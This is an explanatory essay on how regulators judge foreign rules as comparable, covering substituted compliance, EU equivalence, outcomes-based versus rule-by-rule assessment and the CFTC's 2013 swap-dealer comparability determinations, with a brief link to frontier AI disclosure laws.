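# Judging foreign rules by outcomes or rule by rule: substituted compliance, equivalence and frontier AI disclosure

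## What does it mean to accept another country's rules as comparable?

Firms that work across borders often answer to two regulators whose rules have the same aim but differ in detail. A regulator may decide that the foreign rules are close enough to its own that a firm can follow them instead of complying with both sets. This is called substituted compliance in American financial regulation, and the European Union has a similar practice called equivalence. The difficulty is deciding how similar the rules must be.

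Suppose a bank in London sells swaps, which are contracts to exchange streams of payments, to American companies. In an interest rate swap, as the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes it, one side pays an interest rate multiplied by an agreed "notional" amount, and the other pays a reference rate multiplied by the same amount. On a notional amount of $10 million, a company might pay a fixed 4%, or $400,000 a year, and receive payments at the current market rate, which protects it if the interest on its own loans rises. A firm whose business includes offering such contracts is a swap dealer. It must register with the CFTC once its dealing reaches $8 billion in notional amount over twelve months, according to *swap dealer*, a reference page by the law firm Willkie. Once registered, it must meet the American requirements for dealers, wherever it has its head office.

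The bank already keeps trading records and manages its risks under British rules. Both regulators want dealers to be able to pay their debts and show what they traded. But the forms, deadlines and definitions differ, so the bank writes two compliance manuals, files two sets of reports and pays lawyers in two countries to tell it when the rules change.

How much this costs is hard to measure, but one of the few figures comes from securities offerings. In 2008 Australia and New Zealand agreed that a company could offer securities in both countries with a single disclosure document, written under its home rules. IOSCO (2015), the worldwide association of securities regulators, cites a survey of ten firms that had used the scheme. The firms said they saved mainly on legal work and documents, and those that could quantify the saving put it at roughly 55% to 95%. This is weak evidence, because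 the sample was small, included only users of the scheme, and not all of them could give a number. Still, even the low end is large enough to explain why firms lobby for such arrangements.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a version of the bank's problem. The EU and some US states have passed laws requiring these companies to disclose how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The laws have similar aims but different text, and a model sold in both the EU and the US can fall under several of them. A developer may well have one set of test results and one safety framework (its written account of how it handles severe risks). If every authority wants its own version, the developer spends effort on rewording, and the public gets separate accounts of the same model that may be inconsistent. If an authority accepts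 a foreign filing too readily, it may lose the one piece of information its own law was meant to obtain. AI regulators have little practice in weighing these risks against each other, but financial regulators have a good deal.

### The regulators

In the United States, the CFTC oversees futures and most swaps. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock and bond markets, along with "security-based" swaps, whose payments depend on, for example, a single company's shares or debt. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, divided oversight of swaps between the two agencies.

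The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally decides whether to accept foreign rules as comparable. It usually takes technical advice first. For securities markets, that advice comes from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which describes itself as an independent authority (ESMA, 2025).

Several of the disputes between these bodies concern clearinghouses. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a trade, so that each side depends on it for payment rather than on the other. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2021) explains that American futures trades must go through a clearinghouse to make sure that both sides meet their obligations.

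### Substituted compliance, equivalence and their neighbours

Deference is the broadest term. IOSCO's *Good Practices on Processes for Deference* (2020) uses it for any case where authorities rely on one another to regulate or supervise firms across borders, whatever the legal form.

Substituted compliance is a form of deference in which a regulator lets a firm satisfy a domestic requirement by complying with a comparable foreign one, while keeping its jurisdiction over the firm. In the US, the regulator first makes a comparability determination, a formal finding that specified foreign requirements can stand in for specified American ones. For example, a determination from the CFTC (2024) allows British swap dealers that are not banks to meet certain American capital and financial reporting requirements by following those of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. The idea is older than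 the swap rules. Under regulations that date from 1987, the CFTC has allowed foreign brokers to serve American futures customers while following their home rules, according to its *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013).

Under the clause about jurisdiction, the CFTC keeps its power to examine the firm and take enforcement action against it. The SEC keeps the same powers, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* (2025) sets out the consequences for the 39 firms that had told the SEC they relied on its orders. If such a firm breaks the foreign rule, it breaks American law. It must then also show that it met the American rule that the foreign one was meant to replace, and if it can't, it may have committed two violations.

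An equivalence decision is the European Commission's formal finding that a non-EU country's rules and supervision achieve the same results as a given EU law. The Commission says the foreign rules must also be legally binding and effectively supervised. The consequences depend on the EU law. Some decisions only give EU banks better capital treatment for their business in the foreign country, while others allow foreign firms to serve EU customers without opening a branch.

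An equivalence decision can therefore go further than substituted compliance. The European Commission complained of this imbalance in comments that the CFTC summarised in 2013. It pointed out that EU firms trading with Americans would always remain subject to the Dodd-Frank Act, while American firms trading with Europeans could fall outside EU rules entirely if the EU found US rules equivalent.

An exemption, by contrast, releases a firm from a rule without the regulator checking what takes the rule's place. One SEC rule allows foreign brokers to send research reports to some large American investors, among other limited activities, without registering in the US. IOSCO observes that accommodations of this kind generally do not depend on the foreign regime, so the regulator does not need to compare the two regimes or recheck when foreign law changes. Australia's securities regulator offered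 what it called a licence exemption to foreign firms serving wholesale clients, but this was really deference, because a firm qualified only if its home regime was sufficiently equivalent to Australia's.

Harmonization means that countries rewrite their rules until they match. Enough harmonization makes "passporting" possible, in which a firm enters at a single point and then operates in every participating country under one common set of rules. IOSCO notes that passporting may require a treaty or similar legal framework as well as a high degree of convergence. Most pairs of countries have neither, so they have to judge each other's rules as they stand.

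Mutual recognition is a reciprocal agreement in which each regulator accepts the other's regime for the same activities, whereas one regulator can grant substituted compliance without receiving it in return. IOSCO describes the Australian and New Zealand mutual recognition scheme, for example, as resting on substituted compliance in both directions. Use of a reciprocal scheme can still be unequal. By November 2013, Australian issuers had made 1,035 offers into New Zealand under the scheme, and New Zealand issuers had made 80 into Australia.

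### Two choices behind one phrase

Regulators and their critics usually describe the judgement as either "outcomes-based" or "rule-by-rule". In an outcomes-based assessment, the regulator checks whether foreign rules achieve the intended result of the domestic rules, even by other means. In a rule-by-rule assessment, the regulator compares the two sets of rules provision by provision. In the strict form, called "line-by-line", each domestic requirement must have a foreign match.

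Judging rule by rule is a choice about the unit of comparison, while judging by outcomes is a choice about the test of sameness, so the two aren't opposites. The unit of comparison is how much to compare at once, which can be a single provision, a category of rules, or a whole regime. The test of sameness is what has to match, which can be the text, the objective, or the result. An objective is the purpose a regulator states for a rule. A result, or regulatory outcome, is the state of affairs the rule is meant to bring about, described so that someone can check whether it holds.

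An invented case shows how each choice can affect the decision. Country A requires brokers who hold customers' money to file a monthly report of ten items. Country B requires a quarterly report of seven of those items and sends inspectors to every broker halfway between reports to check the other three. Both countries say they want to detect missing customer money. A's regulator also has two goals it can check, which are to learn of any shortfall within two months and to see that customers get their money back. B's regulator is good at finding shortfalls but has weak powers to make brokers repay. A broker from B asks A to accept B's rules.

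| Unit of comparison | Same text? | Same objective? | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single provision (the report) | No. Seven items are not ten, and a quarter is not a month. | Yes. Both reports exist to reveal missing money. | No. A shortfall could stay hidden for three months. |
| Category (reports and inspections) | No. A has no inspection rule for B's to match, and B's report still lacks three items. | Yes. Reports and visits serve the same purpose. | Yes. A report or a visit comes about every six or seven weeks. |
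| Whole regime (including enforcement) | No. The two rulebooks differ throughout. | Yes. Both aim to keep customers' money safe. | No. B finds the missing money, but customers may not get it back. |

On these facts, the broker fails the text test and passes the objective test whatever the unit of comparison. The unit matters only under the result test, where adding the inspections changes the answer in his favour and adding enforcement changes it against him. So a wider unit does not always help the applicant, although firms asking for deference tend to talk as if it does.

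A's regulator can also accept B's report with conditions. For example, it could require B's brokers to send a short monthly statement of customer balances as well. Disclosure rules are well suited to this kind of condition. IOSCO reports that ESMA accepted share prospectuses written under Israeli law if the company attached a "wrap" containing certain additional information required by EU rules.

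The usual contrast between outcomes and rules compares the top left and bottom right cells of the table, and real cases fall near both. Hong Kong and Malaysia agreed to admit each other's Islamic investment funds. The stricter requirement generally applied where their rules differed, and Malaysian managers had to produce a Chinese-language prospectus. When Australia and the SEC compared their regimes for exchanges and brokers, they looked more at general outcomes than at the mechanisms behind them, but they still found different duties towards retail clients and limited the arrangement to Australian wholesale clients.

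A regulator can go through a foreign rulebook one provision at a time and still judge each provision by what it achieves. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC promised an outcomes-based approach, under which foreign rules need not be identical to American ones, but warned that it might make its findings requirement by requirement. ESMA objected that this "chapter by chapter" method was too limited and at odds with the EU's own concept of equivalence. But the CFTC had a practical reason for it. Many countries were still bringing in their swap reforms piece by piece, so there was often no finished regime to judge. IOSCO also notes that an authority judging by outcomes may still review the foreign legislation thoroughly, so a detailed reading of the text doesn't show that the authority is judging the wording rather than the outcomes.

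Official usage blurs the distinction between the second and third columns of the table. Under the CFTC's guidance, an outcomes-based approach will determine whether foreign requirements achieve the same regulatory *objectives* as the Dodd-Frank Act. IOSCO's 2015 list of common regulatory outcomes includes "domestic investor protection" and "reduction of systemic risk", which are purposes until someone specifies how to tell whether they have been achieved. The distinction decides the case of the broker from country B, whose report has the right purpose but arrives a month too late.

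## What is the case for judging by outcomes, and what is said against it?

### What governments and regulators agreed

Deference based on outcomes became official international policy for over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives in September 2013. The leaders of the G20 (2013), a forum of major economies, agreed that regulators "should be able to defer to each other" when the quality of their rules and enforcement justifies it, "based on similar outcomes". OTC derivatives are contracts, including many swaps, that the two sides arrange directly instead of trading on an exchange. The G20 had promised in 2009 to regulate this market more tightly, and by 2013 each country was writing its own rules to do so.

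In July the G20's finance ministers had called for deference based on essentially identical outcomes, but by September similar outcomes were enough. Neither version has legal force, because a G20 declaration is a political promise. The leaders also promised only that regulators should be *able* to defer, so a government could keep the promise by giving its regulators that power, even if they never used it.

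A few days before the summit, the heads of twelve authorities, including the CFTC, the SEC, the European Commission and ESMA, had agreed in more detail how they would assess each other's rules. The second understanding in their report, the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group's *Report on Agreed Understandings To Resolving Cross-Border Conflicts*, is that final assessments should rest on a "flexible, outcomes-based approach". Regulators may compare broad categories of rules instead of whole regimes, and should accept that one country may achieve through supervision what another achieves through detailed rules.

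The third understanding limits the second. If one country requires a trade to go through a clearinghouse and the other doesn't, the parties must use a clearinghouse, even if the two regimes are otherwise comparable. The regulators evidently would not let a general finding of similar outcomes excuse the lack of such a major obligation.

These understandings don't bind anyone either. The chairs of the CFTC, the SEC and the Ontario Securities Commission did not speak for their full commissions, and the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group (2014) said in a later report that it did not intend to limit the authorities' choices about their rules or timing. The shared phrase didn't settle much, either. The CFTC called its own approach "outcome-based" in its *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013), while Commissioner Scott O'Malia, dissenting from the agency's determinations, asked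 for a "flexible, outcomes-based approach" instead.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and reports to the G20, then asked its 19 member jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) what powers they had to defer to each other's rules on OTC derivatives. According to *Jurisdictions' ability to defer to each other's OTC derivatives market regulatory regimes* (2014), 14 had some power to defer and five had none. Brazil was among the five, although the head of its securities regulator had joined in the 2013 understandings. Only Australia, Canada and the US, through the CFTC, had any arrangements in force by July 2014. That was modest progress on the St Petersburg promise, though some authorities were waiting for their own rules and foreign ones to become final.

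IOSCO's reports cover securities markets more widely, but they are just as loose. In 2015 IOSCO sorted the ways of regulating foreign firms into a toolkit of national treatment, recognition and passporting. Under national treatment, a foreign firm generally follows the same rules as a domestic one, however good its home regime is. Under recognition, the regulator assesses the home regime and relies on it. IOSCO said that its account of how regulators assess each other was not a model, a recommendation or guidance.

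IOSCO's 2020 good practices on deference are optional measures that regulators "could consider", but IOSCO found a general consensus among the authorities it surveyed that deference is typically outcomes-based. The authorities also agreed that a regulator may examine a foreign regime more closely when firms from that country pose more risk to its own markets.

### The argument for outcomes

None of these texts obliges a regulator to accept foreign rules, so supporters of outcomes-based assessment have to persuade regulators of its merits. Two SEC officials, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, made an early version of the argument in a 2007 article. They proposed letting foreign exchanges and brokers deal with American investors without registering with the SEC, if their home rules and supervision were comparable in substance to the SEC's.

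The case for judging by outcomes starts from the fact that legal systems can reach the same end by different means. In an April 2013 report to the G20, which the CFTC (2013) published, regulators explained that complete harmonization was difficult because countries differ in their laws, policies, markets and timetables. Company accounts show how much difference a regulator can tolerate. The SEC lets many foreign companies that sell securities in the US prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards without reconciling them to American standards. IOSCO notes that a company using its home country's standards must add that reconciliation.

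The next premise is that matching texts leads regulators to reject rules that are good enough, as in the example of country B's mixture of reports and inspections. The problem gets worse as the rulebook gets longer. Suppose a foreign regime has a 95% chance of matching each of a domestic regime's 60 provisions, independently of the others. The chance that it matches all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A regulator applying a strict line-by-line test would reject nearly every such regime, even if none of the gaps made any practical difference. A sensible regulator would overlook trivial gaps, but it can identify them only by asking what each provision achieves.

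Rejecting foreign rules also does harm beyond duplicated paperwork. The OTC Derivatives Regulators Group warned that uncoordinated rules could fragment markets, make some harder to trade in, and concentrate risk in certain countries. Some governments told the FSB that overlaps and conflicts had delayed their own reforms because they were trying to stay consistent with other countries. These are reasons to take the harm seriously, but neither body estimated its size.

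Financial firms make the same case with more confidence. *CBRF Response to IOSCO Task Force on Cross-Border Regulation* (2015), from the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, reports the view of several such groups that no single tool fits every case but that recognition generally offers the most advantages to policymakers and firms. The firms may be right, but recognition would save them money whether or not it served the public, so their support is weak evidence for it.

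These premises show only that wording is a poor test and that wrongly rejecting a foreign regime is expensive. The case for judging by outcomes also requires that regulators be able to tell whether a foreign regime achieves the outcome.

### Can regulators observe outcomes?

In practice, regulators mostly infer outcomes from laws and institutions. IOSCO describes an assessment in four steps. The regulator identifies the outcomes it wants, chooses how to measure them, gathers material, and evaluates it, against benchmarks where possible. Of the eight most common measures, two are analyses of the foreign country's laws, rules and standards, and another is its membership of international organisations. Regulators assess even "the level of investor protection" by looking for safeguards such as compensation schemes and disclosure requirements.

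Some of the eight measures concern practice, such as whether the foreign regulator uses its enforcement powers effectively and has helped other authorities when asked. But none of them counts the events the rules exist to prevent, such as customers losing money when a broker fails.

This objection is strongest for rare events. A rule meant to prevent a financial crisis may go untested for decades, and no regulator can wait for a crisis to find out whether foreign rules work. Evidence about inspectors, budgets and penalties may be the best available, and it is still more informative than the text of the rules alone. Other outcomes are easy to check. A regulator that wants access to foreign trading data, for example, can ask for the data and see whether it arrives.

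### Does a vague aim make the test too easy?

How a regulator words an outcome can decide in advance whether foreign rules meet it. Almost any country with a securities law could claim to "protect investors". Mondaq's *CFTC and EU OTC derivatives regulation* shows how much the definition can matter. It compares the two sides' rules in 15 categories and rates their approach to implementation as highly similar in only 8, but when it defines the outcome as approach combined with objective, it rates the outcome as highly similar in all 15. Assessing outcomes defined this way did not require anyone to observe the markets. Both sides were also carrying out the same G20 commitments, so their objectives were unlikely to differ much.

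Firms benefit when the aims stay general. In *Methodology for Regulatory Comparisons* (2013), the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, complained that a recent agreement between the CFTC and the European Commission blurred the distinction between the G20's goals and "ancillary" ones, and so placed a heavy burden on comparisons. Confining a comparison to the G20's goals would lighten that burden, but it would also leave out any national rule that served some other purpose, however important that purpose was to the country.

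The remedy is to state an outcome, such as country A's two-month limit, precisely enough that a regime could fail to achieve it. According to IOSCO, the domestic regulator must also be able to achieve the outcome itself, which keeps it from holding foreigners to a standard that its own rules don't meet. But an outcome can be too precise. "Receive a report every month" just restates the domestic rule, while "learn of a shortfall within two months" leaves a country free to rely on inspections.

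### Do discretion and politics decide the result?

An outcomes-based assessment leaves more to judgement than a checklist does, so it gives a government more room to bring in considerations unrelated to the rules. IOSCO acknowledges that trade negotiations may play a role in deference but treats them as outside the scope of its report. The EU and Switzerland told the FSB that they consider whether the other country offers recognition or market access in return. Asking for reciprocity may be a reasonable bargaining position, but it doesn't help establish whether the foreign rules work. It also fits poorly with the G20's call for deference in a "non-discriminatory way".

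The same discretion makes the result hard for firms to predict. IOSCO found that some regulators treat the foreign authority's supervision of firms as an important measure, while others do not assess it at all. A firm could therefore pass in one country and fail in another on the same facts. The timing is also uncertain, because none of the jurisdictions in the FSB's survey gave specific timelines for a decision. The few that offered estimates typically expected at least several months.

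Regulators can reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing what they will ask. The SEC has issued guidance on its process for security-based swaps, along with a questionnaire on supervision and enforcement, and the CFTC sends foreign authorities detailed questions about their rules for swap trading platforms. IOSCO reports that when France and Hong Kong negotiated recognition of each other's investment funds, their regulators sought to settle the schedule and deadlines. With these steps, applicants know what to submit and when, but not how much weight the regulator will give each answer.

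Neither publishing the questions nor changing the method will keep politics out of the decision. A government that doesn't want to recognize another country's rules can decline to start an assessment or let one drag on, whether it plans to compare outcomes or provisions.

### Do lax regimes gain?

Firms can choose where to base their business, so if a regulator accepts the rules of several countries, a firm has a reason to move to the one where compliance costs least. That country's government then has a reason to keep its standards only just high enough to be accepted. A loosely worded outcome makes this easier, because nobody knows exactly where the lower limit is. Regulators call this behaviour regulatory arbitrage, and the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group listed it among the things an assessment should fully take into account.

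One response is to rely less on foreign rules. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a civil society group, called on IOSCO to promote practices for enforcing its members' own laws across borders. This would remove the advantage of moving to a lenient country, if the enforcement worked. But regulators would need evidence from abroad, and the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group pointed out that data protection laws and "blocking statutes", which restrict giving information to foreign authorities, may limit or prevent direct access to a firm's records.

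Deference can help with that problem. All the jurisdictions with power to defer told the FSB that they required an agreement to share information or cooperate in supervision as a condition. The foreign authority therefore has to agree to cooperate before its firms benefit, and the regulator may get information that it could not have obtained alone. The agreement helps little, however, if the foreign authority rarely answers requests.

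A regulator can also keep particular domestic requirements in force, as the third of the 2013 understandings does for compulsory clearing. That removes the advantage of moving to a country that lacks the requirement. This approach works best for obligations the regulator can name in advance, and helps less when a foreign authority has the right rules but enforces them weakly.

### Does line-by-line matching do better?

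Line-by-line matching avoids some of these difficulties. Anyone can retrace the comparison because each finding cites a provision from each set of rules, and a firm can predict much of the result by making the same comparison itself. It also reveals gaps that a regulator looking at the rules' general effect might miss.

For some rules, the outcome depends on the exact details. The CFTC warned that judging foreign rules on swap data reporting would generally require a detailed comparison and technical analysis, because it needed to know whether it could use the data effectively. A full record of every trade in a foreign database may still be of little use to an American supervisor who can't combine it with domestic data.

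Disclosure to investors raises a similar problem. IOSCO explains that one purpose of registering securities in the US is to make companies disclose material information in a standardised way, which helps investors decide what to buy. If two companies each published an honest and complete account in their own formats, investors might still struggle to compare them. If a disclosure rule is partly meant to allow comparison, a regulator judging by outcomes has to consider format too.

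Rule-by-rule matching, however, works badly against lax regimes, where its strictness might seem most useful. A country could copy another's rulebook word for word, hire nobody to enforce it, and still pass a comparison of texts. An outcomes-based assessment at least gives the regulator a reason to ask about inspectors and penalties, and to refuse recognition if they are inadequate.

Comparing rule by rule also leaves room for discretion, and a government that wanted to refuse recognition could easily find a reason. Someone must decide how finely to divide the rules, whether a translated term means the same thing, and what to do with a foreign provision that is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Two good regimes can fail each other's tests if each contains one requirement that the other lacks.

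Any amendment on either side can also undo a finding based on strict matching of texts. Foreign legislators who want to keep their firms' access then have to copy the domestic text, including its mistakes, even when they have found a better way to do the same job. In the approach that IOSCO describes as typical, by contrast, a foreign country can change its rules and keep its positive finding if it can show that outcomes remain similar.

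These weaknesses mostly come from treating a mismatch as decisive. Comparing texts helps to find gaps but is a poor way to judge whether they matter. Japan's Financial Services Agency has compared IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks with Japanese law in a table, and IOSCO describes such tables as a useful starting point before a deeper analysis. A regulator could list the mismatches between two national rulebooks in the same way, then ask whether each one would defeat the purpose of the domestic rule. It would still have to define the outcomes and find evidence for them, but could concentrate on the provisions that differ. For the provisions that match, it would mainly need to check that the foreign authority enforces them.

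## How did the CFTC judge the swap rules of six jurisdictions in 2013?

The CFTC came close to that method in December 2013, when it compared its own rules for swap dealers with those of the six foreign jurisdictions that had registered dealers: Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It faced a deadline because those dealers' temporary exemption from many American rules would expire on December 21 at the latest. The commissioners approved the determinations on December 20, according to a CFTC press release (2013).

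The CFTC had a strong reason to care how firms managed their swaps abroad. In its July 2013 guidance, it recalled that the American insurer AIG nearly failed in September 2008 because of swaps a subsidiary had traded from London. AIG avoided default only with more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, American swap rules apply to activities abroad that have a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce.

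### Two groups of rules and one standard

In the guidance, the CFTC sorted the American requirements for swap dealers into two groups. Entity-level requirements apply to the firm as a whole. They cover capital, the chief compliance officer, risk management, records, reporting swap details to a central database, and reporting large positions in commodity swaps. The nine transaction-level requirements can apply to one trade and not to another. They include sending certain swaps to a clearinghouse, collecting margin (collateral against losses) on others, confirming trades, and publishing trade data in real time.

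The grouping affected when a foreign dealer could use its home rules. If the CFTC found those rules comparable, the dealer could generally follow them on capital, compliance officers, risk management and most record-keeping, whoever it traded with. It could follow them on reporting to the database only when its counterparty was not a US person. Dealers always had to report large commodity positions under American rules, because the CFTC relies on those reports to watch the commodity markets.

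Some banks disputed which requirements the CFTC had classed as transaction-level. Société Générale argued that confirming trades and checking that both sides' records agree are back-office work, which a bank can't easily do under one set of rules for American customers and another for everyone else. The CFTC kept these tasks at the transaction level anyway, partly because this let it leave more trades between non-Americans to their own authorities.

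To replace an American requirement, a foreign one had to be "comparable to and as comprehensive as" it. The CFTC said it would consider all relevant factors, and it named four:

- how comprehensive the foreign requirements are
- their scope and objectives
- how comprehensive the foreign regulator's programme for supervising compliance is
- the foreign authority's power to support and enforce its oversight of the firm

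The list gives supervision as much space as the rules themselves. Foreign supervisors also had much contact with the firms. All but one of the 35 foreign dealers provisionally registered in July 2013 were banks overseen by their home country's banking supervisors, or affiliates of such banks. This helps explain why the CFTC was willing to accept general banking rules where a country had no swap-specific rules.

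The CFTC received conflicting advice on how to judge foreign rules. Banks and trade associations, including J.P. Morgan, urged it to judge each foreign regime as a whole. Two American advocacy groups, Better Markets and Public Citizen, were wary of substituted compliance and wanted the CFTC to examine a country's enforcement record before granting it. The CFTC decided to compare specific rules within 13 categories.

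Foreign regulators, individual firms and trade associations could apply for a determination, and a positive finding would cover every dealer in the jurisdiction that was subject to the rules in question. The European Commission and ESMA applied for the EU. The Swiss applicant was the bank UBS, according to the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Switzerland* (2013). UBS had an interest in a positive finding, and the CFTC generally relied on the applicant's description of foreign law. The CFTC reduced the risk of error by letting foreign regulators correct the descriptions, and it warned that a determination based on an inaccurate description might not be valid.

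### Four steps for each rule

In its EU determination on entity-level requirements, the CFTC applied its "outcome-based" test one requirement at a time. For each of nine sets of American requirements, it described the requirements, stated their regulatory objective, listed the EU laws that the applicants considered comparable, and decided whether those laws met the objective.

The rule on compliance officers, regulation 3.3, was the first to go through these steps. It requires a dealer to appoint a chief compliance officer, who reports to the board or the senior officer and can be removed only by them. Each year the compliance officer must write a report on the dealer's policies, how well they work, and any serious breaches. The compliance officer or the chief executive must certify, under penalty of law, that the report is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The dealer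 must send the report to the CFTC within 90 days after the end of its financial year.

The CFTC's stated objective for this rule was to give a qualified person the independence and authority to run the firm's compliance policies, resolve conflicts of interest, correct breaches, and report every year "to the Commission and the board or senior officer".

In response, the European Commission and ESMA cited the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), the main EU law on investment firms, its implementing rules and ESMA's guidelines. These require a firm to appoint a compliance officer with enough expertise, keep the compliance function independent, and give senior management a written report at least once a year. Because MiFID is a directive, each EU country had to write it into national law. The CFTC relied on the applicants' assurance that the relevant countries had done so without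 any change that mattered to the comparison.

In the last step, the CFTC found the EU standards "generally identical in intent" to its own rule and accepted them, with one exception. EU law did not require anyone to certify the annual report and send it to the CFTC, as paragraph 3.3(f) does. A dealer could still rely on the EU rules if it certified the report it already had to write under EU law and sent it to the CFTC, normally in English. This is a condition in the sense used earlier, and it adds little work because the dealer needs only one report.

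In its finding, the CFTC restated the objective as requiring the compliance officer to "report annually on compliance of the firm", without specifying who should receive the report. The EU rules met this shortened objective, and the CFTC addressed the recipient separately through the condition. A regulator can therefore affect the result of a comparison by deciding which parts of a rule belong to its objective and which are details to settle afterwards.

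### Accepting general rules in place of specific ones

The CFTC was more flexible about wording than its rule-by-rule method might suggest. The clearest case is regulation 23.609, which covers swap dealers that are members of a clearinghouse. A member's failure can disrupt the clearinghouse and harm customers, so the rule gives these dealers eight duties. For example, they must test their positions under extreme conditions at least once a week, check weekly that they could meet demands for margin, and test their lines of credit once a year.

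The EU laws that the applicants cited set no such timetable. They require effective procedures for assessing risk, an independent risk management function, and reports to senior management at least once a year. The CFTC acknowledged that these standards were "not as specific" as its own, but found that they met the objective of protecting the clearing system and customers' money.

The CFTC also relied on the applicants' statement that EU law would require a clearing member to do all eight things, which they listed in the same words as the American rule. If they were right, the two regimes differed only in how much detail they spelled out. But the CFTC did not identify an EU provision that required weekly tests, so it's hard to tell whether European dealers had to run them.

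A dealer also needs procedures to stop it from breaching position limits, which cap how much of a commodity contract one firm can hold. The EU laws the applicants cited did not mention position limits. The applicants argued that a firm's general duty to monitor its regulatory compliance covered its obligations under American law, and the CFTC agreed. The limits continued to apply in full, so the CFTC gave up only its detailed instructions on how to monitor them.

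The CFTC's finding on business continuity is harder to defend. The American rule requires a dealer to have a plan for resuming operations after a disruption, generally within the next business day, and the CFTC included that target in its statement of the objective. Yet it accepted the EU rules because they required firms to plan to recover "in a timely manner". This replaced an outcome the CFTC could check with a general purpose. A supervisor can test whether a firm would be running again within a day, but firms and supervisors could disagree at length about what is timely.

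The CFTC also found the EU's record-keeping rules comparable without discussing the difference in how long firms must keep records. Under the American rule, a dealer must keep the records of a swap until it ends and for five years afterwards, so a twenty-year swap means twenty-five years of record-keeping. The EU provision that the CFTC cited requires firms to keep transaction data for at least five years. Other EU laws may have required longer retention, but the CFTC did not cite any that did.

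The two factors about supervision also play a small part in the findings. The CFTC noted that EU supervisors could demand documents and carry out inspections, but it gave no figures on how often they did so or what penalties they had imposed. Better Markets and Public Citizen had asked for an examination of enforcement history, but the EU notice does not contain one.

### Information that had to reach American regulators

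The CFTC made four exceptions in the EU entity-level determination, all involving information that goes to American authorities. One was the annual compliance report. Another was a quarterly report on risk exposure, which the dealer must give to its senior management, its governing body and the CFTC. EU law required risk reports to senior management only once a year. Under the other two, a dealer must give CFTC staff information about its swaps promptly on request and open its records to inspection by the CFTC, the Department of Justice and American banking regulators.

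The CFTC accepted the EU rules on making and storing records but kept the American rules on access. Although EU supervisors could already inspect a dealer's records, the CFTC explained that the objective of its record-keeping rules would be "impossible to meet" unless the information was available to American regulators. The applicants had cited no EU law requiring dealers to provide it to those regulators.

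An outcomes-based assessment leads to this result as surely as a comparison of texts does. If a rule exists so that a particular authority can read certain records, a foreign authority's access to them does not achieve that purpose. Comparing the rule with the whole of EU financial law would not have changed the result unless some part of that law gave the CFTC access.

The CFTC left some American rules out of the comparison. One was Regulation 23.608, which restricts the agreements that a dealer can make when it clears trades for customers. For example, the dealer may not agree to reveal who was on the other side of a customer's original trade, or to limit how many counterparties the customer may trade with. The CFTC declined to consider this rule because it said the EU had no comparable laws. It did not say whether it had looked for a broader EU rule with the same purpose, like the one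 it accepted for position limits.

In its separate determination on transaction-level requirements, the CFTC gave the same reason for setting aside mandatory clearing and the real-time publication of trades. The EU planned a clearing requirement for the third quarter of 2014 but had none in force. Waiting was reasonable, because the CFTC could not have known how the final rule would work. Still, European dealers gained nothing in the meantime from the two sides' shared intention.

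### Reporting swaps to a foreign database

The CFTC was strictest about reporting swap data. Under American law, firms must report their swaps to a swap data repository, a central database that regulators use to see where risk is building up. Other countries were setting up their own repositories, and a foreign dealer would prefer to report each trade only once.

The CFTC would consider accepting such a report only if it had direct access to all the reported data in the foreign repository. This access had to be at least electronic, in real time and free of legal obstacles. The CFTC would begin the technical comparison only once it had this access, to check that the foreign data had the right fields and covered all the relevant trades. If part of the market were missing or in an incompatible format, regulators could underestimate how much one firm owed to all the others.

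Deutsche Bank objected that comparability should depend only on the foreign country's rules, and the Japanese Bankers Association said that the CFTC did not need access when neither party to a swap was American. The association's objection has some merit, since the United States has less at stake in such trades. But AIG's losses came from a London office that dealt with many non-American counterparties, so regulators have some reason to look at foreign trades before they cause problems in the United States.

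Privacy laws and blocking statutes could also cause a country to fail the test, even if its reporting system was excellent. The CFTC noted that some of these laws restrict a firm from naming the other party to a trade.

The CFTC did not decide on data reporting in its December notices for the EU and Switzerland. Reporting in the EU was due to start less than two months later, on February 12, 2014. The CFTC had given dealers there some temporary relief, but they did not know whether they would eventually have to report the same trades twice.

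### Why a firm could not volunteer

In a footnote to the EU determination, the CFTC says that a dealer that is not legally required to follow a foreign law cannot follow it voluntarily in place of American rules. For example, if a dealer in Paris fell outside MiFID, it would still have to comply with regulation 3.3, even if it copied MiFID's rules on compliance officers exactly.

The CFTC did not give a reason in the footnote, but the rest of its method suggests one. When the CFTC accepts a foreign rule, it relies on the foreign authority to supervise firms and enforce the rule. No authority can penalise a firm for breaking a voluntary promise, so such a promise lacks two of the four factors in the CFTC's standard, supervision and enforcement.

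Under the restriction, each firm has to determine for itself whether the foreign law applies to it. The CFTC specifically warned major swap participants about this, which are firms that must register because of their large swap positions even though they are not dealers. EU law had no matching category, so the applicants could not confirm that it would always cover such firms. The problem was theoretical in 2013, because no major swap participant was based outside the US.

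### What each jurisdiction obtained

All six jurisdictions received positive findings on entity-level requirements, but the CFTC approved transaction-level findings only for the EU and Japan.

| Jurisdiction | Requirements for the firm as a whole | Requirements for individual trades |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Hong Kong and Switzerland | Positive findings on a broad range of requirements | No positive findings |
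| EU | Positive findings on compliance officers, risk management and record-keeping, with four exceptions about reports and access | Positive findings on confirming trades, reconciling records and cancelling offsetting trades; partial findings on trading documents and daily trading records |
| Japan | Positive findings on a broad range of requirements | Partial findings on trading documents and daily trading records |

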